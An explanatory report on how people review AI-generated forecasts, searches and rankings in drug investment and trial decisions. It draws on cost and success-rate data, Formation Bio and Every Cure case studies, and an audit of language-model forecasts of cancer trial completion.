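# Human due diligence when AI tools inform drug investment and clinical decisions

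## What is decided before a drug is bought or tested, and what does AI contribute?

A new medicine begins as a candidate, which is a molecule, antibody or other product that has shown a promising effect in the laboratory. A candidate, its data and the legal rights to it together form an asset, which a company can buy, license or develop. Before investors or drug companies commit money to an asset, they carry out due diligence, investigating its science, safety, patents, market and costs. At a series of decision points, named people use the findings to choose whether to spend more or to expose patients to the product. Because most assets fail, much of due diligence consists of estimating a probability of success, the chance that an asset passes a stated hurdle. AI tools now produce some of those estimates and do much of the reading behind them.

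### From the laboratory to approval

Suppose a small company has a pill that reduces inflammation in mice. In preclinical work, its scientists test the compound in cells and animals to learn what it does and what dose might be safe. Human testing then has three phases. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early testing methods, describes Phase I as a dose-escalation trial, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers, with safety as the main outcome. In Phase II, doctors give the drug to patients with the disease in small trials to study its effect, dose and safety. In Phase III, they repeat the test in larger groups, at the dose the company plans to sell. A late trial succeeds if it meets its primary endpoint, the main outcome the company chose in advance. If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval from a regulator, which in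 the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The most recent large set of success rates comes from Citeline, a company that sells data on drug development. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, published by Citeline's parent company, Norstella, reports that between 2014 and 2023 programmes passed Phase I 47% of the time, Phase II 28% of the time and Phase III 55% of the time, and that 92% of those filed with a regulator reached the market. At these rates, of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, about 470 pass it, 132 pass Phase II, 72 pass Phase III and 67 (6.7%) reach the market.

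The most transparent cost figures are older than the success rates. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs from thousands of negotiated trial contracts and FDA records for 2000 to 2018. The table shows its averages beside the success rates.

| Step | Patients per trial | Length | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Share passing, Sertkaya and colleagues | Share passing, Norstella |
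|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | none | 31 months | $11.8 million | 68% | no figure |
| Phase I | 51 | 28 months | $7.1 million | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 235 | 34 months | $21.0 million | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 630 | 38 months | $89.3 million | 66% | 55% |
| Regulator's review | none | 16 months | $2.6 million | 88% | 92% |

One successful drug, including studies after approval, costs $172.7 million in cash, not counting failures. To include failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divided the cost of each step by the chance that a drug at that step reaches the market. Phase I costs $7.1 million per drug, and on their figures only about one in eight drugs that enter it is eventually approved, so each approval requires about $57 million of Phase I spending. The total across all steps is $515.8 million, or $879.3 million including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere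 in the meantime. Preclinical work makes up 7% of the cash cost of a successful drug but 27% of the total that includes failures.

Other methods give different totals. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) puts the median at $708 million and the mean at $1.31 billion, after the same two adjustments; a few very expensive drugs pull the mean up. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, which covers the 20 companies with the largest research budgets, estimates $2.67 billion per drug for 2025. Anyone who quotes "the cost of a drug" in an investment case ought to say which of these quantities they mean.

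The success rates also need careful interpretation. Citeline's dataset counts drug–disease pairs, so one drug in trials for three diseases appears three times. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the total at 10,954 pairs. Programmes that companies stop for commercial reasons, such as a stronger competitor, count as failures. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) object that the phase-to-phase method itself is prone to bias. Still, the direction within Citeline's own series is consistently downward. Chancellor (2024), writing for Citeline, traces the industry's customary 10% benchmark to a 2014 article that put the chance of approval from Phase I at 10.4%; the figure later fell to 7.9%, and three years after that to 6.7%.

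### Who commits the money, and what they read first

Three groups make most of these decisions. Venture funds buy shares in young companies, often releasing the money in instalments as the science passes agreed milestones. Inside an established drug company, a committee from the research, clinical, commercial and finance departments decides which programmes move to the next phase and which stop. Licensing teams look for assets outside the company, and typically offer an upfront payment, further payments at milestones and a share of sales. Deloitte found that 61% of the late-stage assets at the 20 companies it studied came from outside the company.

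A drug's price depends heavily on its stage of development. According to *Uneven Frontiers* (2026), an essay by Formation Bio, a company that licenses drugs and runs their trials with AI, the upfront payment for a preclinical drug is often tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions to billions after strong Phase II data. In the essay's example of a hypothetical drug with $1 billion in peak sales, value rises most steeply between the Phase I and Phase II results, when it increases fourfold. Phase II provides the first evidence of whether the drug helps patients. A buyer who commits just before Phase II pays far less but takes on the risk of failure in that phase, where 72% of programmes fail.

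The due diligence file contains what these people need to judge that risk. Its scientific part describes the target, which is usually a protein that the drug is meant to act on. It also covers the evidence that changing the target would alter the disease, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the key experiments. The file also includes toxicology reports, any human data, trial protocols, correspondence with regulators and manufacturing plans. Lawyers check who owns the patents, when they expire and whether someone else's patent stands in the way. Commercial staff list competing drugs and estimate how many patients there are, what insurers would pay and what the remaining trials will cost. Some of this information is publicly available from journals, patent offices and trial registries. The rest is in the seller's data room, a confidential archive that serious bidders may inspect.

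The file normally ends with a valuation, which depends on the estimated probability of success. Suppose a Phase II trial costs $100 million and the asset would be worth $500 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. At a 28% chance of success, the expected gain is $140 million less $100 million, or $40 million. At 18%, the same trial loses $10 million on average. Real valuations discount each future payment for time as well as risk (the "risk-adjusted net present value"), but a drop of ten percentage points in this one estimate can still turn a purchase into a refusal.

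### Four kinds of AI tool

AI agents are language models that plan steps and use tools such as search engines and databases. Among AI tools, they do the work closest to a junior analyst's. A user might ask for all drugs in human trials against a given target, with their owners and latest results. The agent searches registries, papers, patents and company announcements, then returns a list or a drafted section of the file. Investors are funding such systems. Dogum (2026) reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Pathos AI raised $237 million in October for a platform whose agents combine clinical, genomic, biological and competitive information to guide cancer-drug development and patient selection.

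Trial-forecasting models start from a description of a trial: the disease, the drug's mechanism, the phase, the number of patients, the primary endpoint, the sponsor's record and any earlier results. They output a probability, such as a 35% chance of meeting the endpoint, which people use to rank assets or put straight into the valuation. Formation Bio expects this kind of prediction to mature last, after molecule design and toxicity prediction, because each new outcome to learn from requires an expensive trial that takes years.

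A much older family of models designs or scores molecules. From the structure of a target protein, or measurements of how known compounds behave, they produce either new structures or scores that predict how tightly an existing compound should bind, how toxic it may be and how the body will break it down. Their appeal is that they can screen far more molecules than a laboratory can. Szalay, in *AI in drug discovery*, an essay for the OECD from about 2023, puts laboratory screening at around a million molecules, commercial computer platforms at a billion, and some companies' private libraries at a million times more than that. Szalay works for an AI drug company, but companies had been using these methods for decades before the current boom. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at AI-enabled programmes in small drug companies and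 found that most used AI to design a molecule, typically against an already known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and fewer still to choose the disease.

Repurposing models perform that last task, matching existing drugs to diseases. They combine data on approved drugs, or on drugs that proved safe but failed, with genetic data, patient records and published findings about diseases. They produce a ranked list of drug–disease pairs, sometimes with a biomarker, a measurable trait that marks the patients likely to respond. Szalay judged the results so far as not "wildly successful". He also argued that a ranking alone is of little use to a drug team, which needs to know why a drug should work before it can adjust the molecule or the choice of patients.

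None of this has yet made drug development cheaper overall. Deloitte, which advises companies on adopting AI, conceded in *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* that AI is probably adding to the cost of each asset.

### How to read a model's score

Five measures recur wherever people judge such tools.

The *base rate* is how often comparable assets succeed, before anything specific is known about the one in question. For a drug entering Phase II, it is about 28%. A model that predicted failure for every Phase II programme would therefore be right about 72% of the time and still be useless. This is why an accuracy figure on its own means little.

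*AUC* measures ranking as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.5 to two trials that later succeeded, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that failed. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83.

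*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed success rates. If a model assigns a 40% chance to each of 100 assets, about 40 should succeed; if only 20 do, the model is overconfident by a factor of two. A model can rank assets well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score in the previous example would leave the AUC at 0.83, because the order stays the same, but would greatly change a valuation based on those scores.

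*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a search worked. Suppose 50 drugs in development act on a certain target, and an agent returns a list of 40 drugs, 30 of which act on that target. Recall is the share of the right drugs that the agent found, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of its list that is right, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. A reader can detect poor precision by checking the list, but poor recall is harder to notice because the missing drugs are not on it.

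### More candidates, and about as many approvals

The case for using these tools rests largely on how many drug candidates there are and how few are launched. Lloyd (2026), in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026*, counted 22,940 drugs in development worldwide in January 2026, up from 13,718 ten years earlier and 5,995 in 2001. Companies added 4,488 new candidates during 2025. The United States approved 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46 novel drugs in the years 2021 to 2025, according to SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*, and had approved another 46 in 2026 by 9 October, according to the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). In *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the IQVIA Institute recorded 79 launches of new active substances worldwide in 2025, or one for roughly every 57 candidates added that year, and it expects 70 to 80 launches a year for the next five years.

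Formation Bio concludes that discovered drugs are becoming abundant and that the scarce skill is knowing which of them to develop. It also says the number of drugs in development per target has risen over two decades from two or three to seven or eight, so a buyer often has to choose between similar drugs. The company makes its money by making that choice, and its figures are somewhat overstated. It says the pipeline doubled in a decade. Lloyd's series does nearly double between 2015 and 2025, but he thinks the 2025 total was inflated because his firm had paused its removal of inactive drugs, and that the pipeline has probably been fairly flat for the past few years. Approvals rose from about 25 a year in the 2000s before levelling off near 50. Delay also explains some of the gap between pipeline growth and approvals. Clinical development took ten years in 2025, according to the IQVIA figures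 in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), so today's approvals come from the smaller pipeline of the mid-2010s.

A more basic objection is that the pipeline figures include preclinical candidates. The venture firm a16z also published the Formation Bio essay, and a reader replied there on 20 June 2026 that these candidates "are NOT drugs" but laboratory projects, most of which never had the quality to become medicines. The reader argued that approvals lag behind candidates because regulators cannot approve poor ones. On this view, discovery remains the bottleneck, and running more trials faster may only produce failures sooner.

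Lloyd's own data partly support the reader's view. Nearly half of the 22,940 drugs are preclinical, and when his team caught up on its overdue reviews, the preclinical count fell by 14% in a year, mostly because the team removed drugs with no recently reported work. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of treatments for acute injury, also supports this view. It traced 83 drug therapies tested in small rodents and found that three, or 3.6%, became novel approvals for the injury studied. However, acute injury is a single field, and nearly half of the 83 had won approval somewhere, usually for a different disease.

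Choosing among drugs remains a problem despite this objection, because the number already in human trials is growing too. During 2025, it rose by 9.1% in Phase II and 8.8% in Phase III. But the objection does affect what a buyer should look for. If most candidates are weak from the start, rejecting them before Phase I saves the most, though at that stage there are no human data and the least evidence for checking a model's score.

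## Where do people review the AI's output before money or patients are committed?

A buyer chooses a drug in stages. Staff cut a long list of possible assets to a shortlist, investigate those few and put the best before a committee. If the committee decides to buy, others must decide whether to start a trial, whether to continue it and whether to pay for the next one. AI now contributes at all of these stages. The people who review its output see very different amounts of evidence, and the later they find a mistake, the less of it they can undo.

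### Seven decision points

The table follows one asset from the first search to the funding of a further trial. Companies divide the work differently, and in a small fund the same few people may do several of these jobs.

| Decision point | What AI supplies | Who decides | Evidence they can inspect | What they can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | Hundreds or thousands of assets, with scores | Search or licensing staff, who set the criteria | Public records for each entry, but nothing on assets the search missed | Everything; a new search costs little |
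| Shortlist | A ranking, summaries and possible reasons why an asset is for sale | Analysts and scientists | Papers, trial registries, conversations with the owner | Nearly everything, though few people return to a rejected asset |
| Full diligence | Draft sections of the file, forecasts, lists of conflicting data | Specialists in toxicology, trials, patents and manufacturing | The seller's data room, raw data, outside experts | The whole purchase; fees and months of work are lost |
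| Investment committee | A scorecard, valuations, arguments against the deal | Fund partners or company executives | The finished file and the people who wrote it | Everything before signing; afterwards only later instalments |
| Permission to start a trial | A draft protocol, predicted enrolment and cost | The regulator and an ethics committee, once the company applies | Laboratory and animal results, manufacturing records, the protocol | Everything until the first dose |
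| Interim safety review | Alerts about side effects, missing data or slow enrolment | An independent committee advises; the company or regulator acts | Results so far, split by treatment group | Future doses, but not harm already done |
| Funding of the next phase | An updated forecast, designs for the next trial | The investment committee, or a new partner | Full results of the completed trial | Future spending only |

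Reviewers have the most freedom at the start, when they have the least information. Someone checking a long list of assets can delete a bad entry in minutes, but later reviewers won't look for a good asset that the search missed. An investment committee has a full file, but its members read most of it in summary, so they depend on the specialists having looked at the raw data.

Once a company has permission to start a trial, it has legal duties to the participants, and an outside committee monitors the results. The committee may also run a futility analysis, which checks whether the trial still has a realistic chance of success. Biogen and Eisai halted two Phase III trials of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one such analysis, according to a PharmaVoice interview with Michael Ehlers, who led Biogen's research at the time. Biogen later reversed the decision to stop, sought FDA approval and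 eventually discontinued the drug.

Some software now covers every step from the long list to the committee's recommendation. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (Seal, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), a review written partly by companies that build such agents, describes one from Convexia Bio. It searches for assets, simulates how each molecule behaves, estimates the market, scores the clinical risk, proposes deal terms and recommends whether to go ahead. Where its methods disagree, it flags the uncertainty and may suggest an experiment. A mid-sized drug company used it to sort its own portfolio and within hours had a shortlist, side-by-side comparisons and a plan for approaching partners. Convexia claims higher recall than consultants achieve by hand, but gives no figures. A committee should be careful with such a file, because agreement between the science, the market estimate and the price can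 look like agreement among several specialists, even if one system produced all three.

### Approval, supervision and audit

"Human review" can refer to three arrangements, and they do not protect money or patients equally well.

Under *approval*, nothing happens until a named person agrees. Investment committees work this way, as do regulators deciding on a first trial. Approval causes delay, which becomes more noticeable as the AI gets faster. Seal and colleagues describe how Tater, an agent made by the company Potato, designed a laboratory test for measuring a virus and wrote the code for a robot to run it. This took 1 hour and 39 minutes, and Potato estimates that the same work would otherwise take one to four months. Staff must still confirm the reagents, the instrument settings and the local quality rules, which Potato says adds hours. The process is still much faster overall, but the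 human check is now the slowest step, which makes it the obvious one for a hurried manager to cut.

Under *supervision*, the work continues unless someone stops it. The committee that monitors a trial works this way, since patients go on receiving doses between its meetings. Seal and colleagues want a similar arrangement for agents that control laboratory robots, in which users would declare in advance what the agent may do and could change or cancel any action immediately. Supervision is fast and takes few resources, but it works only if someone is watching, understands the problem and acts in time.

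An *audit* takes place after money or patients have been committed. It cannot recover the money or protect a patient who has already had the drug, but it can reveal an error that keeps recurring. *From Prompt to Drug* (Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi, 2026) lists what the audit record would need to contain: the software and hardware versions, the input data and the reasoning steps behind each decision. For drug investment, audits are slow because a trial takes years to show whether a choice was good. They are also incomplete, because the buyer may never learn whether the assets it rejected would have worked.

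### Formation Bio: from 8,000 assets to a purchase

Formation Bio acquires drugs in Phase I or Phase II and expects larger companies to sell the successful ones. It is particularly interested in drugs whose owners have quietly stopped developing them. Companies seldom announce such decisions, so Formation Bio's *Searching Across Silence* (2025) describes a way to find drugs that their owners no longer mention.

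The search has three stages. Software first combines two commercial databases with stock-market records to identify who owns each drug, and removes products already on sale. An early run produced more than 8,000 drugs at about 1,100 listed companies. Language models then scan the companies' financial filings, press releases and investor calls, recording when each drug is mentioned and whether the tone is positive, neutral or negative. A drug counts as silent after roughly 12 to 18 months without a mention, although the final scoring uses a window of 18 to 36 months, depending on the drug's phase. In the last stage, a language model (GPT-4o in the 2025 version) checks trial results and web reports and suggests a reason for the silence.

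When a company goes quiet about a drug, the reason matters more than the silence itself. A drug dropped for lack of money may be a bargain, but Formation Bio acknowledges that one that did not work usually cannot be rescued. Its licensing staff therefore treat the reason the AI suggests as a starting point for their own enquiries, and concentrate on follow-up instead of reading thousands of filings.

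Formation Bio's two examples show why the follow-up is necessary. In August 2025, the system flagged AZD2693, an AstraZeneca drug for a serious form of fatty liver disease, because it had disappeared from the company's press releases and investor calls. On 6 November, AstraZeneca announced it was ending the programme after disappointing Phase II data. Formation Bio counts this as a success. The flag did give early warning, but it was a poor lead for a buyer because the drug had failed for the kind of reason that makes rescue difficult. The other example is BMS-986406, a cancer drug that major databases still listed in Phase I. A follow-up check found that its owner's public pipeline no longer included it, though the owner had announced nothing. Neither example led to a purchase, and Formation Bio does not report how many flagged drugs turned out to be available or worth buying.

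Formation Bio's *Known in New* describes a deal that went through. In December 2025, the company licensed a compound now called BLKR201 from Lynk Pharmaceuticals, with rights everywhere except Greater China. The compound blocks TYK2, a protein involved in immune signalling, and can enter the brain. An approved psoriasis drug works through TYK2, so the company had human evidence for the mechanism, but it was still uncertain which other disease to treat.

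For questions like this, Formation Bio's tools gather evidence from genetics, publications, earlier trials and competing drugs across many diseases, and its specialists judge the biological case and the competition. In some projects, the company also compares the records of patients who took a related drug with those of similar patients who did not. It concedes that such comparisons cannot fully separate the drug's effect from other causes. The first participant in BLKR201's Phase I trial received a dose about five months after the deal closed. Only later trials can show whether the company picked the right disease.

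Formation Bio's *A platform engineered for AI-Native Pharma* describes four tools that use the same curated data. Atlas finds and screens assets, Forge designs trials, Apollo helps to run them, and Delphi makes forecasts and looks for weaknesses in the case for buying. Sharing data keeps the tools' outputs consistent, but one wrong entry about a past trial could affect the search, the forecast and the critique together. A reviewer comparing the three would then find them in agreement despite the error. Going back to the seller's original data is a stronger check than consulting another tool in the same suite.

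Ehlers, who became Formation Bio's head of research and development in July 2026, told PharmaVoice that licensing is "fundamentally a judgment business" and that he had seen the same asset look completely different depending on who was evaluating it. Expert approval is therefore an unreliable measurement, which is a good reason to have more than one evaluator.

Much more money now depends on these judgements. On 28 October 2026, Formation Bio announced a $600 million fund to acquire 10 to 15 drug programmes over three to five years and take them through major clinical milestones. Ehlers gave PharmaVoice a lower figure of six to nine programmes over three or four years. Spending the whole fund on 10 to 15 drugs would average $40 million to $60 million each. At the industry's 28% success rate in Phase II, only three or four of them would pass that phase. The case for the fund depends on choosing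 drugs that succeed more often than that, or on running trials more cheaply.

*Formation raises $600 million to fix AI's biotech bottleneck* (Primack, 2026) reports that chief executive Ben Liu expects to cut development spending by 30% to 50%, largely by doing work that drug companies now pay contractors to do. Liu made this forecast while raising money for the company. Each drug will have its own company with separate finances, and Formation Bio plans to sell early successes to large drug companies.

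The investors are mostly foundations, university endowments and hospitals. Formation Bio manages the fund, has put in some of its own money and, according to Primack, will take a share of the profits. So the same company builds the search tools, judges the drugs, runs the trials and benefits from the outcome. Its own investment gives it a reason to choose carefully, but investors in such funds normally have no vote on individual purchases. They gave their approval when they joined, before anyone had named the drugs, and their remaining oversight is mostly auditing.

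### Every Cure: from 75 million pairs to nine programmes

Every Cure, a nonprofit, looks for new uses for approved drugs. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum, a doctor, has been in remission from a rare immune disease for more than 11 years after trying a drug developed for transplant patients. Every Cure's software starts from a knowledge graph, a map of tens of millions of medical concepts and relationships, such as the link between a disease and a protein that is raised in patients with it. Models trained on this map score every drug–disease pair on how likely the drug is to treat the disease. Fajgenbaum said in an interview that scoring all the pairs takes about 17 hours, down from roughly 100 days at the start (Marrs-Riggs and Roche, 2025, *Every Cure*).

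People then review the top of the ranking. The counts below come from Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Drug–disease pairs | 75 million | |
| Opportunities the medical team has assessed | about 8,000 | 0.01% |
| Medical reviews | 99 | 1.2% |
| Deep-dive reviews | 16 | 16% |
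| Endorsements by the Scientific Advisory Council | 11 | 69% |
| Active programmes | 9 | 82% |

The model and the first quick assessment make almost all of the exclusions. Reviewers have never looked at about 99.99% of the pairs. Every Cure's *Matrix Project*, the documentation for the software, gives the total as about 60 million and describes the organisation's physicians as examining the scored pairs. At the team's actual pace of just over 1,000 a month, examining them all would take nearly 5,000 years. Reviewers can remove a bad match near the top of the list, but they have no practical way to find a good one near the bottom. Every Cure also accepts ideas from doctors, researchers and patients, which partly remedies this because those ideas do not depend on the score.

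The medical team asks whether a treatment is likely to work, how much it would help and whether anyone could deliver it. Every Cure's *Unlocking Cures for Those Who Need Them Most* also limits the scope to drugs that are approved in the United States, generic and still in production, and to diseases that are severe and poorly treated. Part of this review, which follows the first ranking, is also automated. Penn Medicine's *Repurposing Impact Project* describes another scoring system that combines language models with fixed rules to rate matches on benefit to patients and biological plausibility.

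Every Cure feeds the reviewers' verdicts back into the software to improve the ranking. This should reduce obvious mistakes, but it also trains the model on what reviewers find convincing rather than on what works in patients. If reviewers regularly underrate an unfamiliar kind of treatment, the next ranking may place it even lower, so reviewers will see fewer such treatments and the error will persist until trial results correct it.

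The Scientific Advisory Council, made up of physicians, researchers and former regulators, gives final approval. It can send a candidate to laboratory studies, to a clinical trial or, if good evidence already exists, to a campaign to make doctors aware of it. The council endorsed 11 of the 16 candidates that received a deep-dive review, so most rejections happen before it meets.

As of January 2026, Every Cure had reported no trial results for its nine programmes. One, for example, is studying in the laboratory whether injections of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, can make cancer less likely to return after surgery. Another informs doctors about a treatable folate deficiency in the brain. One of the most advanced candidates, DFMO, did not begin with the algorithm. It was originally developed for sleeping sickness and is a treatment for Bachmann-Bupp syndrome, a developmental disorder with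 about 20 known cases. The two researchers after whom the disease is named suggested the drug to the family of a boy called Jameson. According to an Every Cure newsletter, his mother noticed improvements within weeks, and he now communicates with signs, a device and some words. Because this is one child with no comparison group, his progress cannot show how much the drug helped. Every Cure is helping the researchers to find more patients and deal with regulators.

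Fajgenbaum's clearest example of a patient who benefited from the ranking is a man about to enter hospice care. His doctors gave him the drug that scored highest for his disease, and he had been in remission for two years when Fajgenbaum told Marrs-Riggs and Roche about him. This, too, is a single case, and the decision differed from the council's. A dying patient with no other options has little to lose from a drug that may fail, whereas a trial commits money and exposes many people to the drug.

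Approved drugs can also reach patients without passing through the council, because doctors may prescribe them for diseases not on their label. Fajgenbaum said that a CBS television report on leucovorin, the drug for the folate deficiency, tripled prescriptions. He also encouraged readers to tell relatives facing breast cancer surgery about lidocaine. For those patients, the last human check is one doctor's decision, perhaps after a request prompted by a news story.

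More candidates will soon need review. The US health research agency ARPA-H will give Every Cure up to $76 million over three years for laboratory studies of at least 20 candidates and trials of 10, according to RARE Daily's *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). ARPA-H's *MATRIX* sets an overall target of at least 30. Every Cure selected nine programmes in its first full year, and at that rate reaching 30 would take more than three years. To meet the target in time, the medical team must work faster or the council must accept a larger share of the candidates it reviews.

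Outside funders can provide a more independent check because their reviewers have no stake in the software that matched the drug to the disease. The charity Cures Within Reach (2026) has invited researchers to propose trials that test AI-predicted matches between drugs and diseases. Across all its programmes in 2025, it used 146 volunteer reviewers and funded 16% of submissions.

### Expert ratings before laboratory tests

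In Google's AI co-scientist study, experts rated the system's ranked proposals as the last step before laboratory tests. The co-scientist is a group of language-model agents that propose and rank research hypotheses, in this case about existing drugs that might treat cancer. Zhavoronkov and colleagues point out that the system has no built-in connection to equipment for making compounds, so a person had to take each proposal to the laboratory.

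Some of the drugs the AI system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited several lines of leukaemia cells at doses the Google team considered realistic for patients. Seal and colleagues call some of the system's claims overoptimistic. Cancer cells vary within a patient, develop resistance and are affected by the tissue around them, and a dish of identical cells reproduces none of this well. They also mention the difficulty of getting a drug into a tumour, which matters less in a blood cancer, but their other objections hold. The result justifies further experiments, but it is far less evidence than a buyer would want before paying for a trial.

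When experts screen an AI's proposals before testing, the results depend on both the AI and the experts. If most of the tested drugs work, the AI's ranking may be good, or the experts may have removed its mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, a laboratory would have to test some proposals that the experts rated poorly and some drugs that the AI ranked low, without telling the people running the tests which were which.

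### A veto, or approval at every commitment

Zhavoronkov and colleagues, who work at the AI drug company Insilico Medicine and at Eli Lilly, want most of these approvals to disappear eventually. They envision a scientist typing a request such as "Design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis" (a disease that scars the lungs). A central model then directs other agents and laboratory robots to choose a target, design and test compounds, and draft the clinical trial. People would intervene as little as possible, because handoffs between teams cause delays and people introduce errors and biases. In the near term, they still want human operators to be able to pause, modify or veto decisions, especially those that affect patients. They accept that legal responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and they think it is neither advisable nor feasible at present to remove human oversight entirely.

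Ehlers expects AI to let Formation Bio handle a larger portfolio, but he wants the organisation to build up its judgement as well as its processes, because each purchase is a bet on biology and execution with incomplete information about both. Similarly, Every Cure requires its council to endorse each candidate before the candidate moves to laboratory studies or trials.

The two positions differ most when nobody objects, because a project subject to a veto continues while one that needs approval waits. A veto is enough when mistakes do little harm and people can detect them early. If a robot fails to make a compound, the lab loses a few days and the instruments detect the failure. When a company buys a drug, however, it spends the upfront payment at once and may not discover a mistake until Phase II results arrive years later. A dose given to a patient cannot be taken back at all. The case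 for prior approval is therefore strong at the purchase and at the first human trial, and the disagreement is mainly about the laboratory work before them.

Even there, a veto may miss errors, which can accumulate along an automated chain, as Zhavoronkov and colleagues themselves point out. If a model predicts a protein's shape wrongly, other models may design compounds to fit the wrong shape, plan how to make them and simulate a trial. Someone with a veto at the end would see a finished candidate and consistent supporting predictions, all based on the same mistake. Zhavoronkov and colleagues report that early agent tools in their own work proposed molecules that chemists could not make or that conflicted with known chemistry, and that experts had to filter them out. They suggest having agents check one another, passing confidence estimates along the chain and placing human checkpoints before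 the highest-stakes decisions.

They also say autonomy should depend on evidence, and propose that developers test each step on a large set of approved drugs before using it in work that leads to patients. By their own account, the models that predict clinical trial results have not met an equivalent standard, because as of February 2026 nobody had externally validated them in real use as guides to trial design.

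## How well do AI models forecast clinical trials?

Published scores for trial-forecasting models range from barely better than guessing to an AUC above 0.9. Much of the spread comes from how researchers design the test. A model can do well on past trials because its input contains traces of the result, or because the result was in its training data, and neither advantage carries over to a trial that is still running. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) measured both effects on Phase III cancer trials. The best of four language models had an AUC of 0.923 on the full public records, but 0.722 on a later set of trials with fewer traces of the result. Both scores are for predicting whether a trial will run to completion, not whether the drug works.

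### From a trial's description to a probability

Most forecasts start from a trial's record in a public registry, usually ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. A conventional statistical model is trained on the records of thousands of finished trials to find which combinations of details are associated with success. One common type, the gradient-boosted tree, adds up the results of hundreds of small decision rules, such as whether a trial has more than 200 patients. A language model can forecast without this training. Fezzi gave each model the record and asked for a forecast as a whole number from 0 to 100.

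Some models also use biological data. Nanjing University's *TrialBench, the First Multimodal AI Platform for Clinical-Trial Prediction, Released* (2025) describes a system with separate neural networks for the drug's molecular structure, the clinical text and the disease codes. A further step combines their outputs.

Other researchers rely on precedent. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retrieved about 15 similar completed trials for each new one and asked a language model to reason about the differences before making a forecast. In their early experiments, adding animal and observational studies consistently made the forecasts worse, which should worry buyers of preclinical assets because they have little other evidence.

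*AUTOCT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoCT, a forecasting system built at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. Language-model agents propose features that might matter, such as the rate of side effects in earlier trials for the same type of disease, and look up their values in papers and registries. A conventional model then turns the values into a probability. The forecast is easier to question because a reviewer can see which features moved it. For a Phase III trial of the drug PEG-Intron in patients with HIV, AutoCT gave a 24% chance of approval, and the choice of primary endpoint and the length of treatment lowered the figure most.

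### Scoring the probability as well as the ranking

AUC measures ranking but not calibration. The Brier score takes account of both:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of trials, pᵢ is the forecast for trial i written as a fraction, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The model in the earlier example gave 0.8 and 0.5 to two successful trials and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three failures. Its squared errors add up to 0.78, so its Brier score is 0.156. Halving every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged but worsens the Brier score to 0.209.

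A forecaster cannot improve the expected Brier score by exaggerating. If a trial has a 30% chance of success, a forecast of 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, on average. A forecast of 10% averages 0.25, and a forecast of zero averages 0.30. The expected score of a forecast p for an event with true chance q is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Developers can therefore use the Brier score to train models as well as to grade them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a fairly small model trained on this type of reward that matched the accuracy of larger ones and was better calibrated.

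A Brier score is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the natural one is a forecast that gives every trial the base rate. If 75.4% of trials run to completion, predicting a 75.4% chance of completion for each one scores 0.754 × 0.246, or 0.185. Lower scores are better, so a model that scores above 0.185 is less accurate than the base rate alone.

### An audit of 675 cancer trials

Fezzi, at the California Institute of Technology, collected 2,366 Phase III cancer trials with results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov and tested forecasts on the 675 that started after 2015, 166 of which had stopped early. In October 2026, four language models received each trial's design, without its title or registry number, and estimated the chance that the trial would be completed. For comparison, Fezzi trained a gradient-boosted tree on the older trials. Claude, an AI assistant from one of the model families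 tested, helped write the analysis code and the text, but Fezzi is releasing every prompt and reply so that others can check the figures.

| Forecaster | AUC, full record | AUC without enrolment | AUC, 136 later trials | Exact registry number given | Brier score, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 69% | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 63% | 0.129 |
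| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.590 | 43% | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.574 | 46% | 0.223 |
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.716 | 0.556 | 0.566 | not applicable | 0.159 |
| Base rate from older trials | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | not applicable | 0.193 |

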